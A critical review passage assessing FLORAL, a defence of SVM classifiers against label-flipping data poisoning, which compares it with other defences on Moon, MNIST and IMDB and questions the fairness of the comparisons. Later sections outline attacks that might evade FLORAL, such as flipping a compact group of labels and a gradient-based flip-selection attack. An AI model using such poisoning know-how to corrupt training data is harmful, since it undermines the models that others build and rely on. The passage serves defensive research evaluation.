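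| MNIST 1/7, ALFA-tilt | 78.8 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 52.6 | 70.5 |

High dimension does not seem to be the main problem for relabelling and Curie, since both did well on the digits, which have far more dimensions than Moon. With 10% of the digit labels flipped by the attack on the largest weights, relabelling reached 97.7% accuracy and Curie 97.4%, compared with 97.8% for FLORAL and 92.0% for a plain SVM. Relabelling's accuracy on the digits collapsed only when ALFA-tilt flipped 25% of the labels, but on Moon it lost nearly nine points even with clean labels.

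FLORAL has the highest final accuracy in five of the six rows, and its largest lead over a plain SVM came on Moon. With 15% of the labels flipped, at points far from the decision boundary, it reached 91.7%, compared with 82.3% for the SVM and 87.1% for the best of the other methods. Moon has only 500 two-dimensional points, so these results don't show how well FLORAL scales.

FLORAL isn't always the most accurate defence. When ALFA flipped 10% of the labels in the Moon dataset, relabelling reached 95.4% accuracy and FLORAL 90.2%. With a different kernel setting and 25% poisoning, Curie reached 74.4% on Moon and FLORAL 72.0%.

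The tables also list each method's peak accuracy, its highest test accuracy during training. By this measure, Curie beat FLORAL on the digits in the fifth row, 88.7% to 85.3%. Final accuracy is the fairer measure, because a defender has no clean test labels to use in deciding when to stop training.

### Smoothing and the centroid filter

Bal and colleagues tested randomised label smoothing, and the centroid filter from Tavallali and colleagues, only on Moon and MNIST 1/7. They didn't test the complexity filter, so the paper has no evidence on how well that filter scales.

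Smoothing reached 55.7% accuracy on clean Moon data at a noise level of q = 0.1, and 50.9% at q = 0.3 and q = 0.4. These results are close to guessing, but even a linear classifier should do far better, because a straight line separates most of the two crescents. The likely cause is an unsuitable set of features. It can't be a failure to scale, because the dataset has only 500 points in two dimensions.

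Accuracy was exactly 50.9% at both noise levels and stayed there when the attacker flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, which suggests that the classifier gave the same answer for every point. This could happen if the inputs are centred on zero and the features include no constant term, because the scores would then also be centred on zero and rarely reach the ½ needed to predict class 1. This explanation is an inference, as the paper doesn't describe the features used for smoothing.

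On the digits, smoothing reached 97.3% with clean labels at q = 0.1 and weak regularisation, compared with 99.1% for FLORAL. The gap grew to 11 points with 10% of the labels flipped. Part of the gap arises because smoothing trades accuracy for a certificate, which FLORAL doesn't offer. The comparison doesn't include certified accuracy.

With ten centroids, the centroid filter classified only 62% to 69% of the clean digits correctly, and 40% to 41% at 25% poisoning, which is worse than guessing. Since Levine and Feizi's two clusters separated the same digits well, the settings or the implementation are a more plausible cause than the data's 784 dimensions. The paper's text describes the filter's performance on MNIST as comparable to FLORAL's, which doesn't match these figures.

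The Moon comparisons with both methods are also flawed because they use FLORAL's peak accuracies under ALFA for poisoned data, identical to those in the ALFA table, whereas the digit comparisons use its final accuracies. The paper doesn't make clear whether the other two methods faced the same attack on Moon.

### How fair the comparison was

Bal and colleagues set the parameters of Curie, relabelling and the kernel correction from the true poisoning rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. They argue that this shows these methods at their strongest, which is doubtful for relabelling. They chose a relabelling threshold of 0.95 for 5% poisoning and 0.75 for 25%, whereas Paudice and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments.

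Suppose the attacker has flipped 25% of the labels at random and the method looks at 20 neighbours. Deep inside a class, at least 15 neighbours have the correct label 62% of the time, and more than half do 98.6% of the time. Relabelling with a threshold of 0.75 would therefore leave 38% of the flipped labels there unchanged. The threshold also protects correct labels near the boundary, but you would need a validation set to tell whether that makes up for the flipped labels it misses. For IMDB, the paper doesn't list thresholds for poisoning rates above 25%, the rates at which relabelling did worst.

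FLORAL also had advantages in these tests. Bal and colleagues tried several values of k on the Moon dataset and reported the best-performing one in their main comparison. Small values worked best on clean data and large ones on heavily poisoned data, so a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to guess. The attack on the digits in the fifth row used the same rule as FLORAL's simulated attacker, so FLORAL was trained against the same attack it was tested on.

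The features matter most for the film reviews, where every SVM, with or without a defence, used embeddings from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB. The paper's description suggests that the fine-tuning used the correct labels, though it isn't explicit. If so, the embeddings already separated positive reviews from negative ones before the attacker changed any labels. Dey and Islam used features of this kind only as a control.

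The paper presents FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa as one of the method's main successes. At 40% poisoning, FLORAL beat a RoBERTa model trained on the poisoned labels by 9.2 percentage points, but a plain SVM on the same embeddings beat that model by 8.7. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the embeddings and the SVM, and adversarial training added only about half a point.

A fairer test would give every defence the same embeddings, from a language model not trained on the IMDB labels, and tune each defence without using the true poisoning rate. Measuring time and memory at several training-set sizes would test the scaling claim directly.

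### Replies and untested attacks

By December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of FLORAL or an attack designed specifically against it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues list it among defences that often rely on heuristics and "have been shown to fail under adaptive attacks". But the three papers they cite as evidence were published between 2017 and 2022, before FLORAL existed, so they could not have tested it. The history of similar defences is still a good reason for suspicion.

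Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may be less effective against other attacks. The way it chooses which labels to flip suggests that relabelling a compact group of examples could be one such attack. An SVM with a flexible kernel can draw a boundary around the group, and the examples well inside it then get a weight of zero. FLORAL would rarely flip their labels back, because it picks only from the examples with the largest weights. Nobody appears to have tested this.

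Newer attacks also choose flips by other rules. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, consider training that combines gradients from many workers, one of whom is malicious. The attacker can choose new flips in every round. Let Δ_c be the part of the clean gradient that belongs to class c. For an example x with label y, the attacker finds the class c with the largest value of

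Δ_c · x − Δ_y · x,

then flips the examples for which this value is highest. For a linear classifier trained on averaged gradients, this choice turns the combined gradient as far as possible from the clean one in that round, though it may not be the best plan over the whole of training.

The attack did substantially more damage than random flips, even with 5% of the labels changed. For the same number of flips, it could do more harm when the attacker had more examples to choose from. The attack assumes that the attacker can read the model's parameters in every round.

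El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention FLORAL as related work but didn't test their attack against it. The settings differ, since FLORAL is designed for a data set that the attacker poisons once, before training. An attacker could still run the same attack on a substitute model and keep the flips it chooses most often. The flipped examples aren't necessarily those with the largest SVM weights, so they would test whether FLORAL protects against flips unlike those it trains on.

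The FLIP backdoor would be another useful test. Deleting examples stopped only part of the attack, so Dey and Islam suggest reducing the weight of suspicious examples or using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. FLORAL's random flips may have a similar effect.
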